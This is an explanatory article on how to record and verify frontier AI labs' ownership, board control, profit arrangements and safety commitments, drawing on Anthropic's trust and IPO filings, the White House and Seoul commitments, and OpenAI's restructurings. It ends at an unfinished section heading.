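# Documenting and verifying the governance and safety commitments of frontier AI labs

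## What is there to record about an AI lab, and what does verifying it mean?

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Several have unusual owners and boards, and most have published promises about how they will test their models and when they would hold one back. Researchers, journalists, investors and officials try to keep track of these arrangements and promises. Documenting them means recording each one with its source and date. Verifying them means checking the company's account against evidence that the company did not write, or could not falsify without a penalty.

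Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example of how slowly such a record fills in. In September 2023 it published an account of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who would come to elect a majority of the company's board. The account said that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed, but gave no numbers. In June 2024 a blogger got numbers from the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document that sets out a company's purpose, classes of shares and voting rules), obtained from the State of Delaware. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one route to changing the trust's powers required 75% of the general voting power until November 2025 and 85% after that. The blogger was not sure that these were the supermajorities Anthropic had meant, since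 the trust's own agreement was still unpublished and might contain others. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out five classes of common stock. These included a single share, for a company belonging to the seven co-founders, that would carry 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

Anthropic left out the figures for the supermajority rules, which already existed in 2023. The founders' share is a separate problem. It did not exist in 2023, so nobody could have recorded it then, and a careful description written in 2024 went out of date.

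A record of an AI lab should cover five things. The first is ownership, meaning who holds the shares and which shares vote. Amazon and Google, for instance, hold a class of Anthropic stock that generally has no votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The second is the board, which needs its own entry because the right to appoint directors does not always belong to the owners. The third is profit arrangements, which determine who gets the money and up to what limit. OpenAI, for example, capped its investors' returns from 2019 to 2025. The fourth is research priorities, meaning how the lab divides staff, money and computing power between making models safer and making them more capable. No public registry collects this information. The fifth is safety commitments, which are the lab's promises about testing, security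 and restraint.

### Legal forms

Most of what an outsider can read about a company's ownership and board depends on its legal form. In an ordinary corporation, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Directors traditionally had a duty to maximize stockholder value, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Lawyers disagree about how far directors may pursue other goals.

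A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no stockholders and may not pay profits out to owners. Its board commonly chooses its own successors. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, is a nonprofit. Unlike for-profit companies, American nonprofits generally have to file a yearly tax return that anyone can read. Anthropic has no such public filings, so the programmer Willison (2026) traced the wording of its stated purpose through certificates that someone else had obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the purpose was to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and in every later version it was "the long term benefit of humanity".

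Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit form that Delaware created in August 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A decision about the balance satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could probably pass that test whether it put revenue well ahead of safety in a particular decision or did the reverse.

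Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs together must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, so $2 million buys about 24,100 of them. By Lichtenberg's figures, 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so 2% is roughly 340 million shares, worth about $28 billion at the same price. Going public therefore cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of more than ten thousand, but did not change the lenient test for directors.

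At least every two years, a PBC must also give its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how the company did. The statute doesn't require the company to show this statement to anyone else, though its own certificate or bylaws may. An outsider may therefore be unable to read the only assessment of its mission that the law requires a private PBC to make.

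The remaining form is the purpose trust, which Anthropic uses. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees misbehave, but a purpose trust exists to achieve a purpose, so somebody else must have the right to enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's version, explains that Delaware law let them give this right to the company itself and to groups of stockholders with a large enough holding over a long enough time, but doesn't specify how large or how long. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust has no duty to make public filings about its governing agreement. The agreement was still unpublished on October 7, 2026.

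### Joint commitments and safety frameworks

The best-known safety promises are ones that the companies made together, to governments. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

1. have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous failures, a practice known as red-teaming;
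2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop ways for people to tell when audio or images come from AI;
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fall short and how they did in safety tests;
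7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the signatories and describes a change in which models the commitments covered. In July 2023, the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released. From September 2023, they applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The earlier wording would have let a company that trailed the leaders ignore much of the list. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on public evidence and point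 out that only the sixth commitment contained a promise to make information public. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the rest.

The 2023 list also doesn't say which test results would make a company hold a model back. Safety frameworks are an attempt to specify this. They are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines them slightly more broadly, as covering how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks in general. Under a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has that capability, the company tightens security around the weights and adds safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards are not ready, it holds the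 model back until they are.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic published the first framework that September. The idea became an international commitment on May 21, 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

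The policy archive AGORA holds the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which has eight paragraphs under three headings. Under the first, each company commits to assess risks before and after release, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will stay below them, and say what it will do if it cannot. The second covers accountability inside the company, with assigned roles and resources, and the third covers openness to outsiders. The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

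The strongest line in the text is a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The UK government's press release for the event, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), featured this promise most prominently. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. The promise is therefore only as strict as the company's framework. By December 2025, twelve companies, all Seoul signatories, had published frameworks. METR's researchers found conditions for halting development in eight of these, but not in those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. All twelve had provisions for updating the framework. Several other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had published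 no framework when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed them in early 2025.

### What the company said, what binds it, and what it did

Three questions about a commitment are easily confused: what the company said, what rule is in force, and what the company did. At the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, but no law held them to it. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A record of the announcement alone would not show whether the companies had done what they agreed to do.

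A lab's practice can also differ from its rules. In October 2026, Anthropic's certificate let the trust elect four of seven directors, but by loops' count one of those four seats was empty, so the trust's choices held three of the six filled seats, short of a majority.

It can be unclear whether a rule is in force. The White House commitments were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" took effect, but the text does not specify whose regulations count or who decides. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, so a company's framework may have begun as a voluntary promise and become a legal duty without any change in wording.

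Each question needs its own evidence. The rows below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence of conduct, but the order of strength is different for the other two columns.

| Kind of evidence | What the company said | What rule is in force | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Conclusive, with a dated copy | Good for a voluntary policy; weak for a charter, since a summary can omit terms | Weak |
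| Press report | Good if it quotes a document | A lead to follow up | Varies with the reporter's sources; sometimes the only sign of a broken promise |
| Official filing | Strong | Strongest, where the filing is the rule itself | Moderate; the company's own words, with penalties for falsehood |
| Sworn testimony | Strong for private remarks | Helpful on unwritten understandings | Strong on events the witness saw |
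| Inspection by an outsider with access | Adds little | Can confirm internal rules | Strongest, within the access given |

Press reports can appear well before the documents that could confirm them. On August 18, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the founders would get stock with extra votes. The S-1 confirmed this ten weeks later. Readers in August could not have known that it would, so the sensible entry at the time was "reported", with the date.

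Official filings belong in the record for different reasons. A certificate of incorporation is itself the rule, so there is little left to verify about what it provides. An S-1 is a company's description of itself, but it differs from a blog post because investors can sue over material misstatements. The US securities regulator does not confirm that it is accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Filings also go out of date quickly. That amendment, dated November 17, was for 825 million shares at $70 to $78, and the next day Anthropic priced 980 million at $83. A filing is also not always public when the company makes it. Anthropic (2026) had submitted a confidential draft on June 1, almost five months before outsiders could read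 the S-1.

Sworn testimony can describe meetings and conversations that no filing covers, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. Its weakness is that witnesses answer questions that lawyers chose to help win a case.

An outsider who can run the model, read internal logs or interview staff depends least on the company's word. But the company decides whether to grant that access unless a law compels it, as testers at the UK institute found. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them. They also reserved the right to withhold some details from the public and share them only with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, so an inspector's findings may reach a government without being published.

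## Which documents show who owns and controls a lab?

Outsiders with no right to inspect a lab have to work from documents, the most basic of which is the certificate of incorporation held by a state government. Founders create a corporation by filing this certificate, and later changes to it take effect only when the company files those too. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where anyone can order copies. Customers can use the Delaware Division of Corporations' order form, the *Certification Sheet*, to request all of a company's charter documents, a filing from a particular date, or the annual reports for chosen years. The fastest service takes an hour. Under the Delaware Code, a certified copy costs $50 plus $2 a page, so a 40-page certificate costs $130.

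The fee covers a copy of the full certificate of incorporation, including the rules for changing it. The annual reports add the directors' names, but neither document lists the stockholders. Delaware has the certificate from the day it takes effect, but nobody announces it, so in practice the public doesn't see it until someone requests a copy. The signer affirms the facts in the certificate under penalty of perjury.

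### Why the certificate is not enough

A certificate of incorporation sets how many votes each share carries. Stockholders can also sign contracts about how they will vote, and Delaware does not require them to file these contracts. In a voting agreement, stockholders promise each other how they will vote, usually so that a particular investor or founder can fill a particular board seat. An investors' rights agreement typically gives large investors regular financial information, and sometimes a veto over certain decisions. If a trust holds shares, its trust agreement determines who picks the trustees and who can change the terms. Directors can sign a board consent instead of holding a meeting to issue shares, set up a committee or delegate a decision to the chief executive.

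In early October 2026, loops tried to describe who controlled Anthropic from its certificate of incorporation and kept running into references to unpublished agreements. The certificate left the definition of "Founders" to a voting agreement. The trust appeared to be a party to that agreement, which might therefore have restricted its choice of directors. An earlier version of the certificate had required either 61% of the directors or one particular director to approve certain decisions, which were listed in another unpublished agreement.

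A proxy can let someone other than a share's owner vote it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes two irrevocable proxies that let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to two charities. A list of stockholders would show the charities, and the certificate would show the votes per share, but neither would show who casts those votes.

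Lenders and suppliers can have influence with no votes at all. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found that contracts with Anthropic's suppliers govern when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press the company. (The article credits a bot as co-author, so anyone relying on its details should check them against the prospectus it summarizes.)

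Private companies seldom publish the contracts that determine who controls them, but Anthropic had to publish many of its own to go public. Its registration statement of October 26, 2026 included 33 exhibits, among them the investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the trust and founder agreements. Nineteen days earlier, loops had called for the trust agreement to be published. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits mentions no voting agreement. Such agreements usually end when a company goes public, so outsiders may never learn what the old one required of the trust. Board consents stay in the company's own records.

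### Nonprofit tax records

Form 990 is the yearly return that nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to FindLaw's *Public Disclosure of Tax Filings of Nonprofit Organizations*, an organization must show its three most recent returns to anyone who asks. Each return names the officers and directors and states their pay, but the organization may withhold the names of its contributors. The return also lists related organizations, so a reader can find a nonprofit's for-profit subsidiaries, but it doesn't set out the voting rights of the subsidiaries' other shareholders.

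These returns can appear long after the changes they report. A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file, or until November with an extension. A change made in January 2025 might therefore first appear in a return filed in November 2026.

An organization normally files its application for tax exemption, Form 1023, once, near its founding. According to the accounting firm Hawkins Ash, the duty to disclose the application extends to supporting documents and correspondence with the IRS. The application is good evidence of what the founders told the government they would do, but it can't show whether the organization still has the same plans. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a legal comparison of the labs' structures, Lévesque (2026) uses OpenAI's 2016 application to document its original goal of developing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity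 as a whole".

A nonprofit that refuses to hand over these documents faces a small daily fine. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* lists a penalty of $20 a day, with a maximum of $10,000 for an annual return (reached after 500 days) and no maximum for an exemption application. Lying on either form is more serious because an officer signs both under penalty of perjury.

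### Securities filings

US securities law requires private companies to disclose little. After selling shares to private investors, a company usually files a Form D, a short notice that names its directors and executives and states the amount raised but does not identify the buyers. When a company decides to go public, it must file an S-1, the registration statement for a public sale of shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes these filings free on its EDGAR database.

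The first public S-1 is a draft. Anthropic left the price and the number of shares blank in its October 26 version and warned on the cover that the information was "not complete and may be changed". Rijo found that the fee table valued the shares on offer at $1 billion, an estimate used only to calculate the registration fee. The eventual sale came to about $81 billion.

Gaps in a first S-1 are easy to misread. When Anthropic's lacked third-quarter results, some people accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing. He argued that 26 days was too little time to prepare the results to the required standard, and expected them in an amendment. The amended filing came a week later, showing third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, and it added text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026)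 in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Companies amend an S-1 to add figures like these and to answer comments from SEC staff. The SEC releases those comments and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so Anthropic's will not be public before mid-December 2026. Until then, outsiders can compare versions of the S-1. The description of governance on the cover hardly changed between October 26 and Anthropic's third amendment on November 17. One small change was that the company would authorize a special class of employee stock immediately before the offering closed instead of when it was completed.

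On November 10, Anthropic (2026) began presenting the offering to investors with a proposed price range, but it could not yet sell shares. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and Anthropic set the price the same day. The final prospectus, which EDGAR labels 424B4, followed with the actual terms and the expected holdings after the sale, including 14.6% of the stock for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, according to Zinner's summary. A citation to "the S-1" should therefore include a date or an amendment number, and the final prospectus is the better source for facts about the company when it listed.

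The final registration statement is also the safer source legally. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over misstatements and misleading omissions in the statement as it stood when it became effective, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, and a deliberate falsehood can be a crime. An error in the October draft that Anthropic corrected before November 18 would not support a section 11 claim. An investor who sued for securities fraud over a blog post would generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

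The lawyers who draft a prospectus choose words that are hard to prove false. On the cover of Anthropic's S-1, the trust "generally has the authority" to elect the company's directors and "is intended to operate as an independent body". The second phrase could remain true even if a trustee turned out not to be independent. Sometimes the cautious wording is informative. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity made headlines as a $112 billion pledge, but *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the S-1's description of the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions".

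A company does not take on a duty by stating an ideal in its prospectus. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Companies may also redact parts of the contracts they attach as exhibits if they treat the information as confidential and judge it not to be material. Anthropic's exhibits show that Google may tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but not what the targets are.

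Listed companies regularly publish further documents, including quarterly and annual reports. A listed US company must normally report a director's departure or a change to its charter within four business days. Before Anthropic listed, loops's evidence that a director had resigned in May 2026 was the director's own LinkedIn post. If a lab belongs to a larger company, as Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, only the parent has to file, and its filings may contain little about the lab.

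### Attorneys general and courts

State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court over what a nonprofit does with its assets. This gives them bargaining power when a nonprofit that controls a lab wants to restructure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both set conditions before OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, and published them. Agreements like these contain specific promises and usually become public when the deal closes. The evidence the officials collected, and anything they asked for but didn't get, generally stays private. If the company breaks a promise, the attorney general can sue, but members of the public usually can't.

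Lawsuits can make public material that no filing rule covers, such as internal emails, board minutes and depositions, which are sworn interviews before trial. Federal court records are on PACER, a website that charges ten cents a page, and volunteers repost many of them free. Documents can take years to become public. Emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged in 2015 came out in late 2024, when Elon Musk's lawyers attached them to a lawsuit against the company. Judges may also seal documents, and each side submits the passages that help its case. An authentic email proves what its author wrote and when, but its claims may be false, since the author was not under oath as a witness would be.

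### Web pages and leaks

Company web pages are free and immediately available, but the company decides what goes on them. Anthropic's *the long term benefit trust* describes a body "comprising five Trustees", but by Zinner's account of the final prospectus, one of the five positions was vacant in November 2026. When Anthropic announced that Chris Liddell had joined its board, it didn't say who had chosen him, and loops had to infer by elimination that it was the trust. Companies can also edit pages without notice, so a citation needs an archived copy, such as one from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

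The wording of a story based on a leak often shows how good the source was. The August 2026 report on the Anthropic founders' voting shares relied on two unnamed people. By late September, Reuters had seen a copy of the filing. Its story, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), quoted the document and gave the founders' exact voting share four weeks before the filing became public. That figure proved correct, but a leaked draft can change before publication, and readers see only the parts that reporters select. Reuters's later story on the public filing, published by KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?*, added that the board will move to staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone. The company may also not say when a leak is wrong, and Anthropic declined to comment on the September story.

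| Document | How to get it | What it shows | What it leaves out | Delay | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State incorporation filings | Order from the state for a fee | Purpose, share classes, votes | Stockholders, private agreements | Hours, once someone asks | Perjury by the signer |
| Nonprofit tax return | From the nonprofit, the IRS or online archives | Directors, pay, related organizations | Most donors' names, subsidiaries' voting rules | Up to almost two years | Perjury; tax penalties |
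| Application for tax exemption | From the nonprofit or the IRS | The founders' plans | Everything later | Little, but soon out of date | Perjury; possible loss of exemption |
| Securities filings | EDGAR, free | Owners, votes, risks, major contracts | Blacked-out terms, board consents | Years for a private lab; days once listed | Suits by investors, SEC action, prosecution |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The official's website or a records request | Conditions on a restructuring | Evidence and negotiations | Until the deal closes | Suit by the attorney general |
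| Court exhibits and testimony | PACER or free copies | Private emails, sworn accounts | Sealed material, unhelpful passages | Often years | Perjury by a witness; court sanctions |
| Company web page | Free online | The company's own summary | Whatever the company prefers to omit | None, but the text can change | Possible fraud or consumer-protection claims |
| Leak or unnamed source | The press | Plans before publication | The full document, the source's motives | Often weeks or months ahead of filings | A correction; rarely a libel suit |

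### Checking the claim that "a trust controls the company"

News stories often shorten a structure like Anthropic's to a sentence of this kind. Confirming it would take at least seven records, all from the same date:

1. The certificate of incorporation, for the number of directors the trust's shares elect and the decisions that go to other stockholders.
2. The stock ledger, or a prospectus, to confirm that the trust holds those shares.
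3. The trust agreement and its amendments, for who appoints the trustees. Zinner reports that Anthropic's existing trustees do, by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board.
4. Any voting or stockholders' agreement that narrows the trust's choice. In Zinner's account, one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval.
5. The bylaws and board consents, for tie-breaking rules and powers the board has given away.
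6. A list of the sitting directors and who elected each, since some seats may be empty.
7. The main financing contracts, for anything a lender or supplier can block.

The fifth item is the hardest to complete, because even a listed company doesn't have to publish most board consents. "Controls" also needs a definition. Under Nasdaq's rules, a company is "controlled" if one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that the company uses the resulting exemption to seat its president on the nominating committee. But Mowshowitz concluded from the same S-1 that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. Both findings can be true, since the trust can elect most of the directors and still be overruled. A safer claim than "the trust controls Anthropic" is that, under the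 final prospectus of November 2026, the trust has the right to elect four of the company's seven directors.

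## How has OpenAI's structure changed, and how do we know?

OpenAI has had three legal structures. It started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary and limited what its investors could earn. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation without that limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the company's shares. Outsiders could confirm each change soon after it happened. The reasons for the changes and the sums involved took years longer to come out, and OpenAI still hasn't published several documents that would settle current disputes.

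### The nonprofit (2015)

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware, and an announcement on its website show that it began as a nonprofit. In the announcement, the founders said they would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The certificate ruled out operating for anyone's private gain. It is the stronger evidence because a state attorney general can enforce it.

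The founders also announced that funders had committed $1 billion. OpenAI raised $130.5 million as a nonprofit, according to an open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees against the later restructuring. In 2015 anyone could have ordered the certificate and confirmed that OpenAI was a charity, but outsiders could not have known how much of the $1 billion it would receive.

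The letter also quotes one of the 2015 emails that Elon Musk's lawsuit made public. In it, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the technology could belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit" while the staff received "startup-like compensation". So the founders were already trying to combine a charity with a startup before OpenAI existed.

### The capped profit (2019)

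On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. It said it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, more than it could raise in donations. The nonprofit's board would control the subsidiary. Investors and employees would sign agreements that put OpenAI's Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". In the Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and to help it, if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

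The announcement capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond that. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds but didn't publish them. According to press reports in 2023, the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. Outsiders knew the cap for the first investors but couldn't calculate how much all the investors together might be owed.

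Altman gave the fullest official description of this structure to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He testified that the nonprofit fully controlled the business, that its directors had to serve the mission, that most of them were independent, that binding commitments capped profits, and that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control.

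### The board removes Altman, briefly (November 2023)

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return, under a board that kept only one of the directors who had voted to remove him.

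The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the governing documents did not show how hard it would be to use that power against the wishes of the staff and of the company that supplied most of the money and computing.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report, of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The summary attributed the directors' dismissal of Altman to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, gave a sworn deposition in Musk's lawsuit. He described writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and was based largely on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The deposition is good evidence of what the directors had read before they voted, but much weaker evidence that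 the accusations were true, since Sutskever got many of them secondhand.

### The plan to end nonprofit control (2024–2025)

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that, for investments this large, investors wanted conventional shares and a simpler structure.

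Not For Private Gain, a letter sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025, made two main objections. The first was that no sum of money could advance the nonprofit's purpose as much as control of a leading AI company. The second was that the attorneys general could make the nonprofit's directors serve the public, but only stockholders, who benefit financially from more profit, could hold the new company's directors to the mission.

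The campaigners had to base their case partly on rumor because OpenAI had announced its intentions but not the terms. Their table of what the plan would change included entries such as "Unknown" and "Rumored no".

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of material on the restructuring, Altman's conduct, the company's safety practices and its directors' outside interests. They compiled it from public documents, news reports and statements by former employees, so it is a good index to the evidence, but each item is only as reliable as its source.

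By then OpenAI had changed course, announcing on May 5, 2025, that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the profit caps would be removed. OpenAI said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The Delaware attorney general's office described a larger role for the two officials, writing in Delaware News (2025) that the change followed their "engagement and prompting."

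### The new structure (October 2025)

Three documents set out the final arrangement. One is the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27. It records that OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction only on October 10 and 13, although Delaware's review had been going on for more than a year. The Delaware attorney general's statement of no objection and the certificate of incorporation of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, followed on October 28.

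Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the abandoned plan and the outcome. Its main findings are these:

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit's board | Company's own board | Nonprofit appoints the directors and can block releases |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
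| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | Not reserved |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The campaigners concluded that the outcome was much better than the plan but worse than the structure it replaced. That seems right about control, but whether it is right about money depends on figures that OpenAI has kept private.

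Descriptions of the deal also disagree about who can remove a director. A law firm's summary, JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, says the nonprofit has "exclusive authority to appoint and remove" directors. That is wrong about removal. Not For Private Gain cites the certificate itself, which also lets a two-thirds shareholder vote remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The error matters less than it might seem, because if votes matched the stakes at completion, those shareholders would hold 74% of the votes and would need about nine-tenths of them to remove a director without the Foundation.

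Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI when the restructuring was completed. Its license to OpenAI's technology, which excluded AGI under the old structure, now includes it. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft will keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until AGI is verified or until 2030, whichever comes first. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

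### Did the nonprofit get a fair price for the profit caps?

A simplified model shows what an outsider would need to know. Suppose that investors and employees hold capped claims that add up to C, and that the company is worth V. Under the old structure, the nonprofit gets nothing until the capped claims are paid and everything after that, so its share is V − C whenever V is larger than C. Under the new structure it gets 0.26V. The old structure is better for the nonprofit when

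V − C > 0.26V, which means V > C/0.74.

OpenAI has never published C. If it were $500 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the old structure would win once the company was worth more than about $676 billion:

| Company's value | Nonprofit's share, old structure | Nonprofit's share, new structure |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
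| $852 billion | $352 billion | $222 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. At that value, the old structure would have been worth more to the nonprofit than the new one only if C was below about $630 billion. The nonprofit gave up the most in the case the caps were designed for, where AGI makes the company worth many trillions. In exchange, it got a stake that is valuable even if that never happens.

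The model treats the company's whole value as if OpenAI paid it out at once. It ignores the nonprofit's reported 2% stake, any growth in the caps, and dilution (the shrinking of existing stakes when a company issues new shares). It also assumes the company would be worth the same under either structure. OpenAI would dispute that, since it justified restructuring by saying that investors would not supply enough money under the old structure.

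The model also leaves out the warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake's price at completion implies a company worth about $500 billion, so the warrant would pay out at a valuation of around $5 trillion, before allowing for new shares. OpenAI called the extra equity "significant" without giving a number. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the deadline gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favor speed, which could bias its decisions about releasing models.

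The first official figure came from the Foundation's tax return for 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the return. On December 31, 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity and rights to about $26.8 billion of shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant, so this would be the first public estimate of its value. The figures took eleven months to reach the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) repeats them.

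Ownership percentages for 2026 are estimates. In March, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion, according to the September update of Not For Private Gain (2026). By the same method, Microsoft's stake would have fallen from 27% to about 23%, assuming it bought none of the new shares. Recent articles that put the Foundation's stake at 26% may be repeating the October 2025 figure.

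### How the mission's wording changed

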